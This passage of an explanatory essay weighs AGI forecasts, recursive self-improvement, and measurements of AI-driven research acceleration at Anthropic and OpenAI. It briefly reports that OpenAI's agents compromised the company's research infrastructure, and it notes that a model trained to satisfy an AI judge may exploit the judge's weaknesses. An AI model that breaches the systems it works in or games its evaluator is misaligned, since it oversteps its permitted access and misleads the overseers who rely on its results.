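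Both camps support many of the same measures whatever happens. In the joint essay, Kapoor and colleagues say that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not rely on alignment as the only defense. They oppose giving current AI independent control of nuclear weapons, data centers, technology companies or government decisions. They want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test systems during and at the end of training, and whistleblowers to have stronger protection. They also want governments to hire people who understand AI well enough to follow its progress. Both sides think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders can use it against cyberattacks.

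In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) look for agreement at a more general level. They argue that people will benefit from AI only if they keep meaningful control over their lives, and that this requires enough stability between rival powers. Neither condition depends on an exact definition of AGI. The AI Futures Project team also see common ground, calling Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents".

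The shared measures need to be in place before AI reaches the threshold, because probably nobody will recognize it at the time. If AI 2027 is right about controls, an audit that begins after a company announces strong AGI would be too late. An early audit would still be useful if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. Starting early is especially important for AI that companies use only internally, because outsiders can't judge it from its effects on the economy. The joint essay says that a rapid and secret improvement in AI would be dangerous, possibly catastrophic, and that governments should watch for one.

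## Can the threshold be reached inside AI laboratories?

A company could make such a leap in secret only if it could build strong AGI largely in-house. AI 2027 argues that this is possible. It predicts that AI will take over AI research and then quickly develop whatever abilities it still lacks. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can finish strong AGI in a laboratory, because they think AI has to learn jobs partly by doing them in the real world, which limits how fast it can learn.

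### A property of the system and its environment

Kapoor and colleagues explain that Narayanan and Kapoor regard any kind of AGI as "a joint property of the system and its environment". Whether an AI can replace the travel agent depends partly on the model, but also on whether it is allowed to use airline websites, whether it can read the client's old bookings, and who pays for its mistakes. The same AI might match her at an agency that had arranged all this and fail at one that hadn't.

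This is a reasonable way to define AGI, but it doesn't follow that building strong AGI will require a feedback loop with the real world, as Narayanan and Kapoor conclude. Whether a key opens a door depends on the lock, but a locksmith with an accurate drawing of the lock can cut the key in her workshop. Whether an AI company could build strong AGI in its laboratory depends largely on how accurately it can represent the world of work there.

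In their feedback loop, a company might release a model, someone builds a booking product with it, and a travel agency tries the product on cheap, refundable flights. It fails in ways no test covered, perhaps because one airline requires a document from only some passengers. The agency's staff write down what they know, and the developer trains the model on the failures. After some months of good results, the agency lets it book honeymoons, and the next round begins with riskier work. Faster computers shorten only the training, so each round still takes as long as clients, managers and regulators need.

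AI 2027 predicts a feedback loop that runs mostly inside the AI company. AI that writes good code lets researchers test more ideas. As AI improves, it also designs experiments and decides which to run, until the research no longer has to wait for people. The research produces better methods, such as ways to learn from fewer examples, and AI built with them does the next round of research faster. After enough rounds, AI can learn a new job as easily as the best people do. It still has to meet the travel agency's clients, but it needs a few weeks with them instead of years.

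### When self-improvement would explode

The mathematician I. J. Good described the second loop in 1965 (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Good reasoned that a machine far better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and predicted an "intelligence explosion".

Better AI speeds up research, but researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work. Suppose the first improvement of a given size takes 12 months, and every later one takes r times as long as the one before. If r is less than one, an endless series of improvements takes 12/(1 − r) months in total. If r is 0.5, the improvements take 12 months, then 6, then 3, and so on, for a total of 24 months. If r is 0.9, the total is ten years. If r is one, progress is steady, and if r is greater than one, progress slows even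 if AI does all the research.

No real series would go on forever, because chips and electricity would run short. But the arithmetic shows that AI could automate AI research without causing an explosion. A company that has doubled its pace once may continue at the new pace, so evidence of an explosion would be a pace that keeps rising.

### Narayanan's argument about self-improvement

In his July keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan said that companies could achieve recursive self-improvement in the laboratory, but that not much else would follow automatically. He distinguished recursive self-improvement from humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence, and argued that none of the four implies any of the others.

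Recursive self-improvement can mean very different things. At one extreme, a language model might suggest hundreds of small changes to its own design while a program tests them and keeps the ones that work. Narayanan calls this "glorified hyperparameter search", meaning an automatic hunt for better settings, which researchers have had for years. At the other extreme, AI would replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas go into AI. If a company announced that an AI had built its own successor, it could mean either.

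Narayanan predicts that self-improvement will soon help with things a program can check, such as speed and efficiency. Humanlike AI also needs creativity, which nobody knows how to test well. He suggests that people think about a problem in very compact terms and improve those terms as they go, so a researcher can sleep on a problem and find it easier the next day. He doesn't think today's AI can do this, but he calls his ideas about creativity hypotheses that need evidence.

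His other examples concern limits outside the laboratory. New medical treatments often need clinical trials that involve thousands of people and last 10 to 15 years. No intelligence could forecast the weather precisely a year ahead, because tiny differences in the atmosphere grow too fast. These are good reasons to doubt that a superintelligence could do anything it liked. They matter less for the joint essay's threshold, because an AI could match the best doctors at everything and still have to wait for clinical trials, as those doctors do.

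The argument from creativity bears more directly on the threshold, but it depends on the assumption that training can't improve what nobody can score. Training can sometimes do this indirectly. For example, a program can reward a model for correct proofs without measuring creativity, and if some proofs require a creative idea, the model must produce one to get the reward. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge, in a note to the joint essay, that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if companies achieve recursive self-improvement.

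### Patel's comparison with mathematics

Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that AI's inability to learn on the job would hold it back, but he has since become much more confident about automated research. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) starts from the year's mathematical results. Toby Ord had objected that AI proves things without asking good questions. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without the ability to ask good questions, and that AI research needs this ability even less than mathematics does.

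Working through thousands of unglamorous ideas would be worth far more to an AI company than to a mathematics department. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a long list of proofs with no new concepts would disappoint them. AI companies want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and they can use it without knowing why it works. Patel points out that the past decade and a half of progress in deep learning required little new theory.

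His example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Many researchers had already seen that a technique called attention could pass information across long texts. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. On this view, progress was slow because nobody had combined and tested the available ideas, and AI has the broad knowledge and persistence to do that.

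Patel still says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. His position therefore requires AI to become an excellent AI researcher before it can learn an ordinary job as people do, and then to discover the learning abilities it was missing.

The comparison with mathematics has two weak points. First, a computer can check a finished proof conclusively and with little compute, whereas checking an idea about training requires training a model. An idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and large training runs are expensive. Second, a company can automatically check whether a model is "smarter" only by using benchmarks, which may measure the wrong thing.

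The CRUX shadow evaluation also gives some reason to doubt Patel's view, because its agents were doing AI research and couldn't judge what their results showed. But they were trying to write academic papers, and much of a laboratory's work is narrower, such as making a training run use less memory. Patel is probably right about this narrower work. It is less certain that agents would discover a new way to learn through the same persistence.

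### Why more code need not mean faster research

Anthropic said in May that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software. Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024, a figure discussed in Kwa (2026), a note by a METR researcher.

This doesn't mean that they did eight times as much research. Narayanan divides a software engineer's work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering something the engineer can take responsibility for. He thinks writing was only about a third of the work before AI. If a 24-hour project included eight hours of writing and AI made that part eight times faster, the project would still take 17 hours, so engineers would work only 1.4 times as fast. AI may also write longer code than a person would, or code for small conveniences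 that people used to skip.

The figure is still impressive, because merging eight times as much code takes more than writing code eight times faster. In the example, engineers would finish 1.4 times as many projects and so produce only 1.4 times as much code. To produce eight times as much, they would need a far larger speed-up or a switch to work that involves more code. Kwa tried several standard economic models, and all implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. This result assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before 2025. Not all of Kwa's colleagues at METR agree with the conclusion.

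People's own estimates also depend on what they are asked. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that participants thought AI tools had made them about three times as fast, but had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI to do many things that weren't worth doing before.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a stricter test, which is whether the company would be just as well off if it gave up all AI assistance and its technical staff could do everything, including meetings, four times as fast. In April, the post judged it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was worth that much.

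### What METR found at Anthropic

The most thorough outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August to late October, and their combined effort equaled that of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

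The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. METR compared how fast scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they rose afterward.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, with other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
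| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment of Anthropic | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

So Anthropic made roughly as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

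METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, though it thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. METR's conclusions are about well-specified tasks, so they don't show that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast at messier work.

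Readers can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it an interest in making its progress look fast. It also had a reason to make its progress look slow, because its safety policy treats a doubling of progress caused by AI as a threshold.

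*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Privately, the company's central estimate was a speedup of slightly less than two times. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but accepted that the true figure could be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

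### How much faster researchers would have to be

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve because companies use more computing and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each source used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If computing still contributes one unit, researchers have to contribute three to double the total from two to four, so methods must improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times because both the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

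Researchers also need computing to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that their output is proportional to the square root of labor multiplied by computing for experiments. If computing stays the same, doubling output takes four times as much labor, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Good ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, which raises the requirement further. Cotra roughly estimates that researchers would need to be sped up ten times, as if each had ten days for every day that passed. Anthropic's staff have informally estimated a speed-up of about 12 times.

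The square root implies that enough labor can always make up for scarce computing. By contrast, in Jones and Tonetti's formula, if σ is 0.5 and labor accounts for half the cost of research, even infinitely fast researchers could only double their output, which is the bottom of Cotra's range. If METR's estimate is right, labor is probably a better substitute for computing in AI research than a σ of 0.5 would imply. That would support AI 2027, because a shortage of computing is one of the main things that could slow the loop it describes.

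### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work in the research organization, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

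These figures mostly measure how much AI the researchers used. Experiments per researcher also reached a record, but OpenAI's computing power had grown. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. People had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the bottleneck.

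In a November update, the agents' performance was still uneven. They completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

Unreliable agents can also slow a laboratory down. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down part of its training system and spent two weeks with reinforcement learning paused on the newest models it intended to release. When stricter security rules later cut computing for the Astra model by 59% in a week, researchers moved most of that computing to other models. Even if the AI 2027 loop stays inside the company, it needs agents that the company can trust with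 its own systems.

Patel reports from Anthropic's September figures that Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic also wrote in *When AI builds itself* that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment. But the company still found large gaps in Claude's judgment about which goals to choose.

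AI agents might contribute a great deal to a company's progress without its models improving any faster than before. If new ideas are getting harder to find, heavy use of agents might only keep that progress from slowing.

### Naam's question

Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a September guest essay for Noah Smith's newsletter, Noahpinion, that such an explosion is not imminent. The record of public models gave skeptics such as Naam some support at the time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, disagrees with the skeptics but accepts that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Naam's separate comparison of company data with METR's time horizons also suggests that models do far worse on a laboratory's real work than on tests.

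The main reply is that outsiders see the models late, because companies use their strongest systems internally before releasing them. Companies also spend far more on running these systems than most customers could afford. According to Mowshowitz, including Anthropic's unreleased models raised an earlier estimate of its acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9, and made the single jump look like part of a faster trend. METR's result also surprised people who take recursive self-improvement seriously, such as Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

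This answers the claim that nothing has changed, but an explosion requires the pace to keep rising. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Salvaggio adds that companies train models by rewarding correct answers to questions that a program can check, and that benchmarks contain the same kind of question. Scores could therefore rise twice as fast while AI's judgment about research hardly improved.

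Smith has since moved away from the dispute, doubting in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that discussions of AI safety should center on such an explosion. For the threshold, an intelligence explosion matters mainly as the fastest way a laboratory might supply the missing abilities.

### Which of the four abilities could a laboratory supply?

Adapting looks the easiest to train in a laboratory. A company can build a simulated office, move a folder or withdraw a tool halfway through a task, and use a program to check whether the agent still finishes the work. Huang and colleagues did something similar in their 18 simulated workplaces. Agents can practice on millions of such changes without harming anyone. But designers can include only the changes they think of, and they may miss cases such as a client who cancels a family holiday because of a divorce she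 doesn't mention.

Learning is harder, but researchers can measure it. A program can compare an agent's scores with and without its earlier experience, so automated researchers would have a score to improve. A simulated job could also fit six months of assignments into a few days. But a simulation can't easily supply delayed feedback from real people, such as a client who realizes in June that January's report misled her.

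AI companies have a partial substitute because they are workplaces too. Their staff correct agents all day on projects that last for months, and the companies can study what the agents remember. This gives them evidence about how AI learns one occupation, the one that matters most in AI 2027, but much less evidence about nursing or selling satellites.

To improve generalization, a company could train a model on some fields and test it on others kept out of the training data. This works well where a computer can mark the answers. For a market report, experts have to judge the result, which might take weeks, though not decades. Using another AI as the judge would be faster, but a model trained to satisfy a judge may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Salvaggio also warns that agents with the same training tend to converge on the same ideas, so thousands of copies may explore fewer ideas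 than we might expect.

Reliability depends most on the outside world. Common failures will show up in a simulation, but a simulated airline website contains only the faults its builders put in. If a real website has a fault that affects one booking in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 real bookings has only about a 10% chance of encountering it. A product that makes a million bookings a week would encounter it about a hundred times a week.

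Deployed products can therefore replace years of careful trials when mistakes do little harm. A reader of the joint essay made a similar objection to Narayanan and Kapoor, that the world is already full of deployed AI systems that produce data. Learning from this data would still be the feedback loop they describe, but much faster than they expect. The companies would also need permission to use the data and some way to tell which bookings had gone wrong.

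Where mistakes can do serious damage, scale doesn't help in the same way. Nobody will let an AI learn to perform surgery or control a power grid through a million unsupervised attempts. Developers of self-driving cars had this problem and took more than two decades to work through it.

AI 2027 could answer that top humans don't need a million attempts either. A good travel agent becomes dependable after a few hundred bookings, because she notices when something looks odd and checks it. If automated research produced an AI that learned and generalized as well as she does, it might need no more practice than she did. Most of what an AI needs to become reliable, even at dangerous work, might then come from a laboratory.

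Even if an AI reached the threshold inside a laboratory, people outside would still have to decide whether to trust it. A hospital lets a newly qualified surgeon operate partly because thousands of people with similar training have done so safely. The first AI surgeon would have no such predecessors, however quickly it had learned.

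## When might AI reach the threshold, and why do forecasts disagree?

Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought strong AGI was as likely as not to arrive by 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively, according to the November 2025 joint essay by Kapoor and colleagues. When *AI 2027* came out that April, their median dates were 2028, 2031 and 2031, but they pushed them back because of later events and a better forecasting model. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no median, but they expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs until at least 2075. All five thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029.

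That agreement lasted a year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that AI would probably surpass human AI researchers in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

### What each forecast is about

Many forecasts that seem to conflict give dates for different events. The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo and Lifland work, uses a series of milestones. An AI is an "automated coder" when the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It is a "superhuman AI researcher" when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Both milestones are easier to reach than the joint essay's threshold, because each concerns a single line of work.

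"Top-expert-dominating AI" matches or beats the best human experts at nearly every kind of cognitive work. This is very close to strong AGI, but the definition doesn't cover physical work, and a company could meet it with a system that nobody outside the company had used.

Dates for the easier milestones have also moved a lot. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless people chose to slow down.

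The word "superintelligence" adds to the confusion. Patel wrote in November that he expected superintelligence by 2030, but he describes it as AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which is roughly the threshold rather than something beyond it. Earlier in the year, he would have said it was most of a decade away or more.

Surveys of AI researchers have produced much later dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites a 2023 survey in which the median researcher gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the organizers asked instead about automating every occupation, the median answer was 2116, although an AI that could do every task could presumably do every job. Because the answer shifted by 69 years with the wording, the survey is weak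 evidence for any particular date. An older survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), put even odds at around 2040 to 2050.

A newer panel has 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert expects AI to assist in 18% of American working hours by 2030. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the panel gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. One critic argues that the organizers misread the answers to that question, so the 23% may not be a probability.

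In an Epoch AI podcast from the first half of 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who both worked there at the time, forecast AI's effects on the economy. Erdil thought it would take about 30 years to develop AI that could do any job a person could do remotely. Barnett expected AI capable of producing very rapid economic growth in 10 to 15 years, but thought growth would take about 20 years or slightly longer to exceed 30% a year. He was 70% to 80% sure that AI as good as people at everything would produce such growth.

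*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) estimates that by 2030 AI will do most text-based tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88% to 97% of the time, a lower bar than matching top humans. The estimate is extrapolated from more than 60,000 ratings that experienced workers gave to AI's work on such tasks.

| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Forecast | Compared with the threshold |
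|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen | April 2025 | Strong AGI | Medians 2028, 2031, 2031 | The same, without deployment |
| Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen | November 2025 | Strong AGI | Medians 2030, 2035, 2033 | The same, without deployment |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | November 2025 | People no longer better than AI in many jobs | At least 50 years away | About the same |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 | Easier |
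| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Easier |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | About the same, for cognitive work |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027 | Easier |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI equal to the best experts in every field | By 2030 | About the same |
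| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Median 2047 | Slightly harder |
| Erdil | Early to mid-2025 | AI able to do any remote job | About 30 years away | Slightly easier |
| Barnett | Early to mid-2025 | Growth above 30% a year | 20 years away or slightly more | Harder |
| Mertens and colleagues | July 2026 | Most text tasks done adequately | 88–97% success by 2030 | Much easier |

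Forecasts of roughly the same event still range from next year to 2075 or later, so different definitions explain only part of the disagreement.

### How the AI Futures model turns trends into dates

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes three stages in the model behind the AI 2027 authors' forecasts: automating coding, automating research taste (judgment about which experiments are worth running), and an intelligence explosion. The model measures progress in "effective compute", which counts better software as extra computing power. If a new method halves the computing needed to train an equally good system, effective compute doubles. The authors choose a range of values for each input, and a program simulates many possible futures. The spread of arrival dates across those simulations is the forecast.

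Predicting when the first stage will arrive requires an estimate of how capable an automated coder would have to be. The model originally based this estimate on METR's time horizons, but people disagreed about how long a task an automated coder would have to manage. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other methods. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other, which the project prefers, extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

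A simplified version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. Let U be the uplift today, V the uplift that an automated coder would provide, and D the number of months in which U − 1 doubles. (The formula uses U − 1 because an uplift of 1 means no speed-up at all.) The wait in months is

D × log₂((V − 1)/(U − 1)).

In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2 for today's uplift, 20 for the uplift from an automated coder, and five months for the doubling time. These estimates imply about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Changing one estimate at a time shows which matter most.

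| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| An automated coder's uplift is 32 | September 2028 |
| The doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Today's uplift is 4 | September 2027 |
| Today's uplift is 1.2 | May 2029 |

The date depends more on how useful AI is now, and how fast that is changing, than on how useful it has to become. Yet nobody knows today's uplift very well. The 4 comes from an April survey of Anthropic's staff, who may have overestimated it. The 1.2 is the top of the range METR found in a study, and METR thinks this range is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

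In the full model, uplift doubles faster as AI takes over more of the work, while slower growth in computing or staff would delay progress. Halstead and Lifland then adjusted the results using their own judgment. Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which seemed too confident to Halstead, who lowered it to 60%. Lifland also moved his dates later, partly because the model leaves out possible shortages of training data.

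Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on time horizons, revenue and uplift gave nearly the same date for an automated coder. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but all three forecasts extrapolate the same recent progress, and the same few people guessed the inputs. They tried not to look at the results while choosing their estimates, though Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before choosing his.

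The November revision mainly reflects METR's report on Anthropic, which implied that AI was making the company's models improve 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of the forecasting model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speedup by then. Lifland and colleagues therefore kept only the simulated futures that matched this speedup, and in those the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required the speedup in May to have been 1.2 times, which implies slower growth. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

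METR's result was so unlikely under the model that it suggests something in the model was wrong. Its authors accept this but don't yet know what the error is. Keeping only the futures that match the result leaves the model's structure unchanged, so the February 2027 date is only as reliable as the assumptions that made the result look improbable.

One of those assumptions concerns research taste. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant of the model that splits taste into two skills: knowing which small experiments will work at a large scale, and knowing whether a better score reflects real-world value. If both improve at the speed the AI Futures Project assumes, top-expert-dominating AI arrives in June 2027. If the second improves at a sixth of that speed, the AI arrives in February 2029. The slower speed is also a guess, but it is plausible because researchers get quick feedback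 on the first skill and not on the second.

### Requiring all four abilities

AI reaches the threshold only when it has all four abilities. Suppose each ability has a 60% chance of reaching top-human level by a certain year. The chance of having all four by then is about 13% (0.6⁴) if they arrive independently, but 60% if they arrive together. If they arrive independently, each ability would need about an 84% chance to make the chance of having all four 50%.

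The median date for reaching the threshold can shift by years depending on whether the four abilities arrive together or independently. If each ability is certain to arrive between the start of 2027 and the start of 2047, and is equally likely to arrive at any time in that period, the median for each is the start of 2037. That is also the median for the threshold if all four arrive together, but if they arrive independently, the median for the threshold is late 2043.

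AI 2027 in effect assumes that the four abilities arrive close together, because automated AI research would produce whichever ones were missing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that automated research delivers all four by a certain year, and that otherwise each has an independent 20% chance of arriving by then. Each ability then has a 60% chance overall (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2). The chance of having all four is about 50%, almost entirely because of the shared cause, compared with 13% if the four 60% chances were independent.

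Narayanan and Kapoor's view suggests a lower chance of each ability and a weaker link between them. They expect AI to need experience of real work, and what it learns from booking flights may do little to help it handle a new kind of research. But the abilities are not fully independent, because if hospitals and airlines are slow to let AI practice, reliability and learning could both come late.

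The abilities overlap, so they are unlikely to be completely independent. For example, an agent that notices its own mistakes becomes more reliable and also has something to learn from. But results from 2026 suggest that they don't improve at the same rate. GPT-6 Astra mastered ARC Prize's unfamiliar games in September, but it was slow to correct outdated notes when conditions changed in Huang and colleagues' simulated workplaces.

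### Extrapolating trends and reasoning from the past

AI 2027 extrapolates trends in AI itself, such as uplift and benchmark scores, to estimate when they will reach a certain level. This can mislead because a trend can continue for years without including the ability that matters. Narayanan and Kapoor start from earlier technologies, whose effects depended on slow changes in how people worked. Their comparison can fail if AI makes those changes itself.

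Erdil's argument in the Epoch AI podcast combines the two. He accepts that AI has improved very fast at mathematics and programming, but thinks that economic value depends more on ordinary competence, such as following a plan and changing it when something goes wrong. People tend to judge how hard a task is by how few people can do it, so they are impressed by theorem-proving but overlook the difficulty of assembling furniture, which nearly everyone can do.

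Erdil suggests that these common skills will be the hardest for machines. People vary enormously at chess, which evolution probably never selected for. Machines needed roughly 100,000 times more computing, along with better software, to go from the level of an average club player to that of a world champion. When nearly everyone is about equally good at a skill, evolution may have refined it for a very long time, leaving machines much more to match. This is a version of Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy are often hard for computers.

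Some of Erdil's evidence is out of date. The podcast's example of weak planning was Anthropic's Claude taking 72 hours to get through one cave in a Pokémon game, but agents can now finish software tasks that take a person a week. Erdil also considered revenue a better guide than mathematics, and revenue has grown very quickly. In the podcast, he thought it plausible that OpenAI would make $100 billion a year by 2029. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue had passed that rate by July 2026.

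Other skeptics accept that AI may soon automate AI research but doubt predictions about what would follow. One is Tadepalli, who largely endorsed METR's findings on Anthropic in an explainer before writing *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). The AI Futures model treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to top-expert-dominating AI as one more milestone of AI research. People who forecast later dates usually think this step needs data from other fields, which is slow to collect. METR's report can't settle this disagreement because it covers only AI research.

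Tadepalli also thinks more computing power for experiments probably caused part of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, AI caused less of it than the 80% METR guessed, and the AI Futures Project's figure of 1.7 is too high.

Where people work may influence their views. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and found that academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading AI companies. Company staff see unreleased systems and internal data, but their employers benefit from high expectations, so the difference doesn't show which group is right.

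The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar split among forecasters. In a pilot study, they estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two, three times the normal pace. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent records. METR has since estimated that the pace at one company is about twice the earlier one.

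### Development, deployment and deliberate delay

The median forecasts in the joint essay are for when someone develops strong AGI, but AI stops being normal, in the essay's sense, only once people have also deployed it. If deployment took five more years, Lifland's median of 2035 would become 2040, outside the decade the essay discusses. AI 2027 predicts a short gap between development and deployment, because the first important user would be the company that built the system.

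Narayanan and Kapoor think AI has to learn jobs partly by doing them, so they can accept that progress in laboratories is rapid and still expect the threshold to be decades away.

Since August, the AI Futures Project has also made clear that its dates assume development goes as fast as technically feasible. A treaty, a new law or an agreement between companies could delay AI without showing that the forecast was wrong. Lifland and colleagues are calling for a pause in the hope of preventing the outcome they forecast.

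### How earlier forecasts turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. It would have worked quite well to assume that whatever they promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

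Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026. Todd had given only a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd forecast a score of 23% by the end of 2026. That was well above the average forecast, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

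One-year forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also almost exactly right about RE-Bench and fairly close on two other tests, though they underestimated Cybench, which tests hacking skills, by 20 percentage points. Todd's longer-range forecasts predicted too little progress, partly because it was unclear in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would last. They were often halfway between the old trend and the faster new one, which continued.

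The acceleration is visible in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which can still track progress after individual tests saturate. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The AI Futures Project used 161 as the current score in August, and *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. That 13-point rise took about three months, but it would have taken eleven at 14 points a year. This could be a jump rather than a lasting change of pace. The index also has no score that corresponds to top humans, so extrapolating its trend can't by itself predict when AI will reach the threshold.

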